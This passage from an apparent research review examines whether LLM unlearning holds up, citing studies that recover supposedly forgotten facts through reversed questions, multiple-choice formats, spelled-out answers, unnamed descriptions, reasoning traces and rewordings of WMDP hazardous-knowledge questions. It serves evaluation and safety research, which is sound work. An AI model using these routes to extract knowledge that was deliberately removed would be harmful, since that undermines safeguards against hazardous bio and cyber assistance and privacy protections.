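There also appears to be no published test of whether an unlearned model reveals more when a user misspells the target's name. The nearest study, *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), changes the training texts instead of the test questions. It hid parts of the forget set, rewrote it or added watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in generated text. RMU and NPO remained about as effective as they were with the original texts. This suggests unlearning can tolerate imperfect training data, but a model trained on clean text could still respond differently to a misspelling such as "Steven King".

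Nishida and colleagues found consistency across small spelling differences, which gives some reason to expect forgetting to survive a misspelling. But if unlearning changed only the response to the correct spelling, the same consistency could let the model link "Steven King" to Stephen King and answer as it did before.

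## Reworded questions and changed answer formats

A question about the same fact can take very different forms, even without an alias or another language. For example, the answer to "When was Stephen King born?" is "1947". A paraphrase such as "What is Stephen King's year of birth?" keeps the name and the answer. A reversed question such as "Which horror novelist was born in 1947?" gives the year and asks for the name. A change of answer format keeps the fact but has the model write the answer differently, such as by giving the letter of a multiple-choice option or writing the year one digit at a time.

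Judging by their training objectives, the methods should be weak against different changes. Using gradient ascent or NPO to suppress the answer "1947" should help when the question is paraphrased, but not when it is reversed so that the answer is "Stephen King". Refusal training may have little effect on multiple choice, where the model picks from a list. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity, so its success should depend on which features of a text trigger that disruption.

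### Paraphrases

SUITE, the test set by Peleg and colleagues, covers four topics: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro extract 25 facts, which they checked with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact then became three questions:

| Type | Example | Answer |
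|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | 73 |
| Indirect | How many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | 73 |
| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Challenger |

Each question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Scores reflect the worst case across all variants, and each fact counts for four percentage points.

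To find out what a simpler question set would miss, Peleg and colleagues rebuilt the kind of set that Singh and colleagues had used, which consists almost entirely of direct questions. Their version had SUITE's 25 direct questions about the Challenger disaster, 15 variants of each, and a retain set of 125 questions about related topics. They used it to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then tested the model on new variants of all three types of question.

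The table gives the percentage of facts that the model retained. The PDU method treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |

All five methods did well on the direct questions, which test paraphrases. Four of the 25 facts still leaked after NPO and one after RMU, counting a fact as leaked if it came out under any variant of the question. So forgetting can hold under new paraphrases when the training set contains other paraphrases of the same questions.

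Unlearning does not always hold, even with training on paraphrases. Singh and colleagues also used such training, but in their tests on historical facts, worst-case scoring raised the RMU model's score more than the original model's.

In *OFMU*, Asif and Amiri (2025) removed 5% of TOFU's invented authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They then tested it with paraphrases, questions that need two or three steps of reasoning, and questions in another language that ask for an answer in English. The scores below measure forget quality, averaged over three runs, and higher is better. OFMU is their own method, which alternates between forgetting and repairing the model's other knowledge.

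| Method | Paraphrase | Several steps | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Every method did best on paraphrases. Scores were 0.03 to 0.07 lower for multi-step questions and 0.04 to 0.08 lower for questions in another language. These differences are small, since most of the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03, but they are all in the same direction. The result for multi-step questions agrees with that of Shah and colleagues. The last two columns never differ by more than 0.02, which is too little to rank them.

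The table doesn't show how much forgetting a paraphrase undoes, because Asif and Amiri give no score for the original wording in this test. Their main results can't serve as the baseline, because those scores are on a different scale. Gradient ascent, for example, has a forget quality of about 10⁻¹¹⁹ in the main results and 0.21 in this test, and a paraphrase could hardly have improved its forgetting that much.

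### Questions turned round

Reversing the question made a much larger difference in the SUITE tests. After NPO training on direct questions, four facts remained known when the question asked for the fact, and 23 when it asked for the topic. PDU's result was similar. Training had made answers such as "73" less likely, but "Challenger" appeared only in the questions, so the forget loss did not directly make it less likely.

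The results for indirect questions support this explanation. These questions have the same answers as the direct ones, and adding them exposed only three more facts for NPO. The suppression of "73" seems to have carried over fairly well to a question that didn't mention the Challenger.

RMU failed in another way. Adding indirect questions raised its score from one fact to 20, although the answers had not changed. Peleg and colleagues noticed that "Challenger" with a capital letter always disrupted the model, even in unrelated questions, but "challenger" in lower case did not. Indirect and reverse questions normally omit the name, so they would not trigger this disruption. RMU's loss permits this outcome when the forget texts share one name.

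Another possible explanation is that the models inferred the answers to indirect questions from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* argues that a fact can survive unlearning through correlated facts. Inference may account for some of the leaks, but it would not by itself explain why the same indirect questions exposed 19 more facts after RMU and only three after NPO. The two methods must have left different amounts of knowledge available, whether of the facts themselves or of related ones.

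JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea", did much better. It left no facts recoverable through direct or indirect questions and three through reverse ones. Gradient difference left two recoverable through reverse questions, but the model's general-knowledge score fell from 86% to 64%, so part of the method's success probably came from wider damage to the model.

Every reverse question in this test has the same expected answer, the Challenger disaster, so a model can often answer correctly without remembering the particular fact. The original model got all 25 reverse questions right but only 23 direct ones, so it recognised the disaster from two facts that it could not state. After unlearning with RMU, the model's score of 100% on the reverse questions shows that it still recognised the disaster from a description of any of the facts, but not that it could still state all 25.

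Recognition can still matter. If a company has promised to remove a private person's medical history, a model that names the person when given a diagnosis reveals the same link as one that gives the diagnosis when given the name. Being able to name a famous accident is much weaker evidence that a model retains detailed knowledge of it.

These figures also come from only one small model and one event, which Peleg and colleagues also used to choose the settings for each method. A difference of one or two facts means little. But the gaps between 4 and 23 facts for NPO and between 1 and 20 for RMU are too large to be explained by a few unusual questions. Adding reverse questions and more varied retain questions to the training data greatly reduced the problem for NPO but not for RMU.

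### Other answer formats

The ORT benchmark by Ye and colleagues tests whether forgetting holds when the task format changes. It covers the 200 famous people in RWKU and tests knowledge about them in four formats, including plain questions, multiple choice and answers spelled out letter by letter. Ye and colleagues tested two models and measured the probability of the correct answer.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, refusal training reduced the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions but by less than 6% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent reduced it by 42% on plain questions and by 15% when the model had to spell the answer.

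Ye and colleagues describe two patterns of failure. In the first, which they call cross-task transfer failure, a method changes how the model handles one kind of task but not another. They attribute it mainly to refusal training and DPO. A model that has learned to answer "Who wrote The Shining?" with "I do not know" may still choose "B. Stephen King" from a list.

The second pattern, unseen token generalisation failure, occurs when a method suppresses an answer's tokens but the model can still express the answer in other tokens. Ye and colleagues associate it with gradient ascent and NPO. For example, "Stephen" may be a single token in ordinary text, but "S-t-e-p-h-e-n" needs tokens for separate letters. Training that makes the single token less likely need not affect the letter tokens.

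Scores on the retain set, which covers other people, help to test the first explanation. Refusal training reduced the probability of correct answers to plain questions by 58% in the forget set and 48% in the retain set. If it had removed knowledge of the target people, answers about other people should have changed little. The model had mostly become more inclined to refuse plain questions, whoever they were about. An evaluator who looked only at the forget set would have counted this over-forgetting as success.

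This agrees with Ma and colleagues' results. Their refusal-trained model could often still pick out correct answers that it no longer generated itself.

Even the order of the answer options can matter. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines this in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. With ordinary training, LLaVA memorised particular questions more than the knowledge behind them, so the researchers trained it on each question with the options in four orders to make it learn the content. They then applied unlearning to the questions with the options in their original order and tested other orders, including a reversed one not used in training.

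Of the forget questions in the ScienceQA test set that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order. For a model retrained without the forget set, the figure was 6%. A model is unlikely to guess correctly in every other order, and the retrained model's result shows how often a model can answer correctly from other knowledge. So the 19-percentage-point difference is good evidence that unlearning had suppressed some answers only in the original order.

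On a second test set, MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect does not appear everywhere. It also varied with the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At the two higher rates, the figure for ScienceQA ranged from 7% to 38%, but it exceeded the retrained model's figure for every method.

### Text derived from the forget set

A test can also change the original wording without asking a question. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether common measures of unlearning give similar results for the forget set and for new sentences derived from it. The study was meant to test the measures more than the unlearning methods. Some of the seven measures are based on how probable a text is, while others estimate whether it was in the training data or how easily the model could be made to reproduce it.

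To produce the new sentences, Jia and colleagues first trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set. They then had software repeatedly rephrase text based on the forget set, so that the vectors for the new sentences moved away from those for the originals. They kept a sentence only if it met three conditions:

- the further training had made it more probable, which suggests that it contains something a model can learn from the forget set
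- its vector was far from those of the most similar sentences in the forget set
- the original model found it probable enough to count as fluent text

They compared the two sets of sentences with a standardised difference:

d = (M_derived − M_forget) / s

M_derived and M_forget are a measure's average scores on the derived sentences and the forget set, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which describes how much scores vary within the two sets. A positive d means the derived text appears less forgotten. Jia and colleagues treated a measure as inconsistent if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

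The study applied NPO and RMU to three models and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic online comments and WMDP's biology material. Using seven measures gave 126 comparisons, of which 77 (61.1%) were inconsistent. The derived text appeared less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in the other nine. RMU accounted for 43 of the inconsistent results and NPO for 34.

The problem was far more common for the novel (38 inconsistent results out of 42) than for the biology material (22 of 42) or the toxic comments (17 of 42). This may be because a novel has characters, a plot and a style that a model can carry into new sentences. The overall figure of 61.1% isn't typical of every kind of forget set.

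The gap also grew when Jia and colleagues required the derived sentences to be further from the originals. This suggests that the effects of unlearning, or at least the measures of it, weaken as text becomes less similar to the forget set in the model's representation. But the researchers deliberately looked for difficult cases, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary rewording would get around unlearning.

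It also does not establish that the derived sentences reveal retained knowledge, because Jia and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a model retrained without the forget set. A language model generated the derived sentences, and a filter kept only those that were reasonably probable. A model that had never seen the novel might therefore also assign them higher probability than the novel's own sentences.

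Their fan fiction example has a similar weakness. They trained Llama 3 on 12 fantasy novels and on fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. On a measure that estimates whether a text was in the training data, sentences from the novel's fan fiction appeared less forgotten the further their vectors were from the novel's. But the fan fiction had been in the training data and was not in the forget set, so the measure may have correctly detected it. The study is a good reason not to rely only on scores for the original text, but SUITE and ORT provide more direct evidence about questions.

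### What each method depends on

Paraphrases that keep the name, answer and format appear to be the mildest change. They can still expose facts, especially when an evaluator tries many of them, but other changes led to much larger failures with the same models. The change that matters most depends on the unlearning method.

Methods that suppress an answer, such as gradient ascent and NPO, are most vulnerable to questions that call for different output, for example by asking for the topic instead of the fact or by having the model spell the answer. Refusal training is more vulnerable to a change of task, and multiple choice is the clearest example. RMU is most vulnerable when the question leaves out a name that the forget texts share.

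*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning works mainly by disrupting the model's focus on the keywords in a prompt that support the correct answer. The knowledge can return if the prompt emphasises those keywords, while methods that disrupt every word in the prompt damage the model more widely. This fits RMU's reaction to the capitalised "Challenger" and the wider damage from gradient difference. It does not explain NPO's failure on reverse questions, which seems to come from the choice of answers in training.

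ORT covers 200 people and two models, so its findings about answer formats have a broader base than the RMU and NPO results on the Challenger disaster. JensUn's low scores on the same Challenger questions suggest that such failures can be avoided, even when the training set contains only direct questions.

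## Descriptions that never give the name

In most of the tests so far, the target's name appears in the question or the expected answer. SUITE's indirect questions leave it out of both, but they cover only four topics. Maharjan and Liu's ShadowBench also leaves out the name, and it covers hundreds of people. Each question states one fact about an unnamed person, and the model must choose a second fact about the same person from four options.

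One question describes somebody who founded the spaceflight company Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct option describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. A model can connect the two descriptions by recognising Jeff Bezos, who is never named.

### How the questions hide the person

Maharjan and Liu took their facts from a January 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so that the models they tested could have seen them in training. They ranked people in technology, tennis and acting with a popularity score:

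S = 0.5·V + 0.3·R + 0.2·L

V, R and L are the person's percentile ranks within their field for page views, references and article length. The well-known group comes from the top 10% and the obscure group from the bottom 10%, leaving out people with very short articles. There are 84 well-known people and 397 obscure ones, with about 3,500 questions for each group. A person with N suitable facts yields N(N − 1) questions, because each fact can serve as the description in a question about each of the others.

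Even with the names removed, models in the first version of the test could match "she" in the question with a woman in the options, so the researchers replaced every pronoun with "the subject". Models then used dates to rule out people from other eras, so the wrong options now come from people within 25 years of the target. Phrases such as "Best Actress" still gave away the person's gender, so in the final version all four options concern people of the same gender.

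These changes lowered some scores. Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 57% on well-known actors in the first version, 48% in the second and 44% in the third. But Llama 3 8B's score on the same group rose from 36% to 52%, so removing cues did not always make the test harder.

### Harder before any unlearning

Maharjan and Liu measured the effect of the name alone by putting it back into the question and leaving the options unchanged. The table shows the percentage of questions about actors that models without unlearning answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

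| Model | Well-known, named | Well-known, unnamed | Obscure, named | Obscure, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 52.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 78.4 | 61.7 |

Without the name, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 20.6 points on obscure actors but by only 1.5 points on well-known ones. The two small models showed the opposite pattern, probably because they knew too little about the obscure actors for the name to help. A model may therefore know two facts about a person but fail to link them, so these questions need their own baseline.

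### Forgetting Elon Musk

The main unlearning target was Elon Musk. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned his Wikipedia article into 300 question-answer pairs, with instructions to name him in each one. Maharjan and Liu used these pairs to train Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. For each method, they chose the version of the model that had forgotten the most while still writing coherent text.

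They then tested only the questions that the original model had answered correctly after identifying Musk in its reasoning. The original models therefore score 100% on the first three measures below. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a rise on general text is a sign of damage.

| Model and method | Correct about Musk | Musk named in reasoning | Correct about other people | Perplexity on general text |
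|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| Gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
| NPO | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

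Some of the correct answers are probably due to chance. If a model retains a share k of the answers and picks at random from four options for the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, Qwen3-8B retained between 45% and 58% of the answers about Musk, and Llama between 13% and 20%.

Qwen3-8B also lost about a quarter of its correct answers about other people. Much of its loss on Musk was general damage, because its accuracy on him was only 5 to 18 points lower than on the others. Llama's low scores are weak evidence of whether forgetting depends on a name, because the model had become much worse at everything.

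Maharjan and Liu conclude that current methods act as superficial filters that block direct questions but leave the underlying knowledge in place. The Qwen3-8B results fit this conclusion, but the evidence that the model failed on direct questions is weaker than it looks. Gradient ascent made the correct answers about Musk much less probable, but the average word overlap between those answers and what the model wrote fell only from 0.311 to 0.272.

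NPO lowered the overlap to 0.112, but the score on the retain set also fell, from 0.272 to 0.102. In a gentler NPO run, the overlap fell to 0.100 even though the correct answers were still almost as probable as in the original model, so that drop probably reflects a change in how the model phrased its replies rather than a loss of knowledge.

Maharjan and Liu also did not test the unlearned models on multiple-choice questions that name Musk, although they ran this control on the unmodified models. The training questions named him and asked for a written answer, whereas ShadowBench questions omit his name, offer options and let the model reason first. Ye and colleagues found that refusal training had little effect on multiple-choice questions, even when the questions named the person. If Qwen3-8B also scored about 65% with Musk's name in the question, the score would be due to the format rather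 than the missing name.

Maharjan and Liu also don't report how many of the tested facts were in the forget set. Ma and colleagues found that forgetting doesn't readily spread to other facts about the same person. If a fact survives but was never in the forget set, that still counts as a failure to forget Musk, but it isn't evidence that describing him without his name gets around training on that fact.

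The number of questions is a smaller concern. All six of Qwen3-8B's percentages for Musk correspond to whole numbers out of 77, which suggests that there were 77 questions. That is enough to rule out pure guessing, but the questions reuse a much smaller number of facts about one man.

### Names in the reasoning

The second measure in the table is what Maharjan and Liu call the latent entity leakage rate:

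L = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[a name in T appears in r_i]

N is the number of questions, r_i is the model's written reasoning on question i, and T is a set of names that identify the target, such as the full name. The bracketed term is 1 if any name in T appears in the reasoning and 0 otherwise.

Maharjan and Liu prompt the model to work out which real person the question describes, and they give it a worked example that names Marie Curie. Naming Musk was therefore part of the task, although they say that the model "covertly" reconstructs the name. The result is still strong evidence of remaining knowledge, arguably stronger than the accuracy score. A model can guess the right option out of four, but it is unlikely to produce "Elon Musk" from a description unless it still links him to the facts.

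To test whether the model was using the name, the researchers took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, which they interpret as causal evidence that the model relies on writing the name. But the instruction conflicts with a prompt that asks for the person's identity, and it may have disrupted the reasoning in other ways. A comparison with an equally awkward instruction, such as a ban on an irrelevant word, would help show how much of the drop came from that disruption. The model also still answered most of the questions correctly, so it did not always need to write the name.

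Measuring leakage by matching names misses reasoning that reveals the person or fact indirectly. *REDaCT* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for reasoning models, also counts indirect reconstruction as a failure. *CiPO* (2026) has a language model rate each piece of reasoning from 0 to 1 for how much it retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten knowledge.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, then used OpenAI's o3-mini to sort the model's reasoning on WMDP questions into four categories. In 19.7% of cases, the reasoning supported the correct answer, correctly ruled out a wrong one or added relevant knowledge, although the final answers made the unlearning look successful. This is much lower than the rate for Musk, but the studies differ in method, subject and measure.

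*R-TOFU* (2025), a version of TOFU for reasoning models, reports that models could still reveal content they had been trained to forget, even when told to think less or not at all.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* that a model's reasoning is not a direct reading of what it has stored. They taught a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model about 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase, then applied NPO to the final answers only. Given the start of each phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers but in 83% of its reasoning. The usual interpretation would be that the reasoning revealed stored knowledge that the answers did not.

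The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a short neutral sentence, without changing the model, and the share of answers containing the phrase fell to 37%. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the share to 100%. Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap between reasoning and answers neither proves nor rules out hidden memory. In another model, the marker that ends the reasoning was often missing, so their software found the phrase in only 8% of the reasoning, while every answer contained it.

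This warning applies only partly to ShadowBench. The audited model had learned to recite each author's biography in its reasoning and might have been repeating a template, but nobody had trained Qwen3-8B to recite Musk's biography in answer to these descriptions.

### Well-known and obscure people

Maharjan and Liu also used NPO to make Qwen3-8B forget people in the other groups. The well-known target from technology is again Musk, which suggests that one person represents each group.

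| Field | Well-known: correct | Well-known: named | Obscure: correct | Obscure: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

They infer two kinds of leakage. For well-known people, the model recovers the name and uses it to connect the facts. For obscure people, its knowledge is too weak to produce the name, but it still links the facts to each other. They consider the second kind a worse threat to privacy because a filter for the person's name would not catch it.

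The results for the well-known actor count against the first explanation. The model named the actor in 76.7% of its reasoning but chose the right fact only 36.6% of the time, so recovering a name doesn't ensure that the model can use it.

The figures for obscure people are much less certain. Each person has about nine questions on average, before Maharjan and Liu exclude those the original model got wrong. A score of 62.5% could be five correct answers out of eight. They also don't report how often the original model named these people, so the 0% may not be an effect of unlearning.

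Two facts about an obscure person may also share a clue, such as the same small company or type of product, so a model could match them without knowing anything about the person.

A finding in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) gives some support to the idea that links between attributes survive unlearning. In Mistral-7B, gradient ascent raised the average loss on proper nouns in the answers by 0.037 and on common nouns by 0.016, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If this training disturbs names more than ordinary words, descriptions made of ordinary words may survive it better.

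### How often a fact appeared in training

Well-known people appear more often in training data, and there is better evidence that this frequency affects unlearning. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reported that strongly memorised examples are harder to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested the effect of frequency directly by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. Some of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, with the same facts in varied wording.

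The researchers then used questions and answers to remove one kind of fact, such as each person's employer. After gradient ascent, the smallest model answered fewer than 20% of these questions correctly for both groups, so on direct questions alone the two groups looked equally forgotten. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, it scored about 20 points higher for the people who had appeared more often in training.

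Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that data. Common facts were harder to remove than rare ones. Even when the model stopped answering paraphrased questions about a common fact correctly, its performance on true-or-false versions stayed above 99% of its original level.

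Popularity can also make unlearning more damaging. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, divided 11,600 Wikidata facts by the page views of their subjects. They trained each model on all the facts, then removed either the most popular 10% or the rarest 10%. The table shows the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1. "Other facts" are those in neither group.

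| Model and method | Popular facts | Other facts after removing popular ones | Rare facts | Other facts after removing rare ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B before unlearning | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
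| NPO | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Unlearning hardly reduced Gemma's recall of the popular facts. In Llama, gradient ascent and NPO reduced recall of popular facts more than rare ones, but unlearning the popular facts also did more damage to other knowledge. So popular facts seem harder to remove without damaging other knowledge, though not always harder to suppress.

Most of the rare facts were also new to Llama. Before the extra training, it scored 0.54 on popular facts and 0.05 on rare ones, measured on slightly larger sets. Ma and colleagues found that recently added people are easier to remove, which could explain part of the difference between popular and rare facts.

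These results make it plausible that Musk's name would survive unlearning better than an obscure person's. They don't explain why the model would still answer 60% to 90% of questions about obscure people, since rare facts should be easier to remove.

### Other routes to the same fact

Answering a ShadowBench question takes two steps, recognising the person and then connecting them with another fact. Shah and colleagues found that models revealed forgotten facts more often when questions had more steps. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of step matters. It combined single facts into six types of question, with 500 of each type from Wikidata and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books.

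Their measure of forgetting allows for questions that were already hard:

F = 1 − A_after / A_before

A is accuracy before or after unlearning. F is 0% if accuracy is unchanged, 100% if the model gets everything wrong after unlearning, and negative if accuracy improves. The researchers tested six methods on three models. The first column of numbers below gives the average over all 18 combinations, and the other columns give results for two methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

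| What the question requires | Average | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 44% | 71.9% | 22.0% |
| Following a chain of facts | 43% | 60.6% | 33.0% |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 36% | 63.0% | 6.8% |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 34% | 26.8% | 10.6% |
| Eliminating alternatives | 39% | 31.4% | 81.3% |
| Recognising an alias | 47% | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Finding what two things share | 53% | 44.3% | 87.9% |

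Extra steps did not consistently recover more forgotten information. Forgetting was weaker on chains than on direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations and stronger in the other eight. Results varied greatly with the unlearning method. Eliminating alternatives often recovered answers despite NPO on Llama, but RMU suppressed most of those answers while leaving direct recall largely intact.

The alias questions cover far more facts than Liu and colleagues' test of nine people. On average, forgetting was slightly stronger with an alias than with direct recall, but it was weaker in 11 of the 18 combinations, by about 20 points in several.

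277Qian and colleagues may disagree with Shah and colleagues about chains because their questions require different kinds of answers. The chains from Shah's group end at the forgotten person, whose name the model must supply. In the chains from Qian's group, the forgotten fact can be a middle step. For example, one question is on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. The hidden step is France, and the answer is Europe. A model that had forgotten his nationality could still guess Europe from his name or because there are few continents.

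Damage to a model's general abilities can have the opposite effect. One of the six methods halved Llama's score on a separate reasoning test, and a model with such damage may fail a multi-step question even if it retains every fact involved.

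## Hazardous technical terms

A person is a relatively simple target for unlearning because an evaluator can list the person's names and aliases. A hazardous subject is harder because it covers many facts and procedures, each of which may have several technical terms, abbreviations and everyday equivalents.

Legitimate scientists also use many hazardous technical terms, so a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may use the same ones. A model that reacted only to those terms would fail to help the researcher and might still answer an attacker who avoided them.

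The risk depends on whether the model gives out knowledge that somebody could use. A model poses little risk if it can name a dangerous substance but can't explain how to make it. Another model could explain the steps without ever writing the name. For a harmless comparison, suppose developers want to remove a model's knowledge of cardiology. The model should then fail questions about both "myocardial infarction" and "heart attacks", which are the same thing, but still be able to explain what a muscle is.

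The choice of training texts can favour some terms over others. Li and colleagues trained on separate texts, not on WMDP's questions. For biology, their forget set consisted of research papers that the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for certain keywords and had a language model keep only passages with detailed offensive content. A keyword search misses passages that describe the same technique in other words, so this forget set probably favoured standard terms.

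### How WMDP stands in for dangerous knowledge

The published version of WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues first released a version with 4,157 questions, so scores from the two versions are not exactly comparable.

Academics and technical consultants worked out the stages of an attack in each field, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The test cost more than $200,000 to develop.

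A public test of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. WMDP therefore tests proxy knowledge, which leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. Experts removed questions they considered too sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitivity.

To check whether the public questions were good proxies, Li and colleagues used 122 sensitive biology questions that had been removed from the public set and kept private. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on both sets before and after unlearning with RMU. Both times, it scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is good evidence that forgetting extended beyond the public questions, but it comes from one model and one method, and the private questions had the same format as the public ones.

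### What a low score shows

Guessing would score about 25%, so the share of above-chance performance that survives unlearning is:

K = (A_after − 0.25) / (A_before − 0.25)

A is accuracy as a fraction. K is 0 if the model does no better than guessing after unlearning and 1 if its accuracy has not changed. The table gives K for the RMU results of Li and colleagues.

| Model | Biology: before | Biology: after | K | Cybersecurity: before | Cybersecurity: after | K |
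|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 16% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 17% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 11% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 16% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 18% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 21% |

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help one, because a model may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

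A model could also score low while still holding the knowledge, if it can't express it in this format. To test for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's internal vectors. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence that RMU did more than suppress the model's answers, but a linear probe can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

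Li and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the test. It can't distinguish memorisation from understanding, and many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. It doesn't measure whether a model would give useful help over a long project. Its questions also stay fixed as threats change. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

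Unlearning that lowers a model's score on hazardous questions can also lower its scores in neighbouring subjects. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on a general virology exam fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, while its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. In computer security it fell from 65.0% to 45.0%, but in college computer science only from 50.0% to 49.0%.

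Li and colleagues found the same problem with harmless subjects. When they used RMU to remove international and professional law, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model should have kept, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics much less, from 45.6% to 41.2%.

These losses could come from forgetting the technical terms or the underlying facts, since virology exams share both with the hazardous material. Telling which requires questions that test the same facts in different terms.

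### Rewording and missing answers

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, changed the questions in 42 ways. The changes that worked best used plainer vocabulary, translated the question, or added five answered questions on another subject before it. They tested Zephyr-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after unlearning with RMU or LLMU. Their version of LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

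Besides their WMDP experiments, they tried to remove all knowledge of biology. They trained the models on Wikipedia articles about biology and tested them on ten biology and medicine subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

Most of Doshi and Stickland's results start below the guessing baseline, partly because they chose settings by looking for a version of each model that scored under 20%. Random guessing would normally score higher, so this rule favours models that often give no valid answer, which counts as wrong.

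The scoring method makes a large difference to measured accuracy. For the WMDP tests on Zephyr, Doshi and Stickland used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. They measured 14.6% on biology and 10.6% on cybersecurity, while Li and colleagues, who took the most probable of the four letters as the answer, had measured 31.2% and 28.2%.

They also report accuracy on answered questions only, which makes it possible to account for the difference. If A is overall accuracy and A_ans is accuracy on answered questions, the share of questions answered is A/A_ans. Giving the model a one-in-four chance on all the others produces an adjusted score:

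F = A + (1 − A/A_ans) / 4

For the Zephyr model, F is about 30% on biology and 29% on cybersecurity, close to Li and colleagues' figures. The two studies therefore seem to agree on how much the model could still answer and differ mainly in how they treat missing answers.

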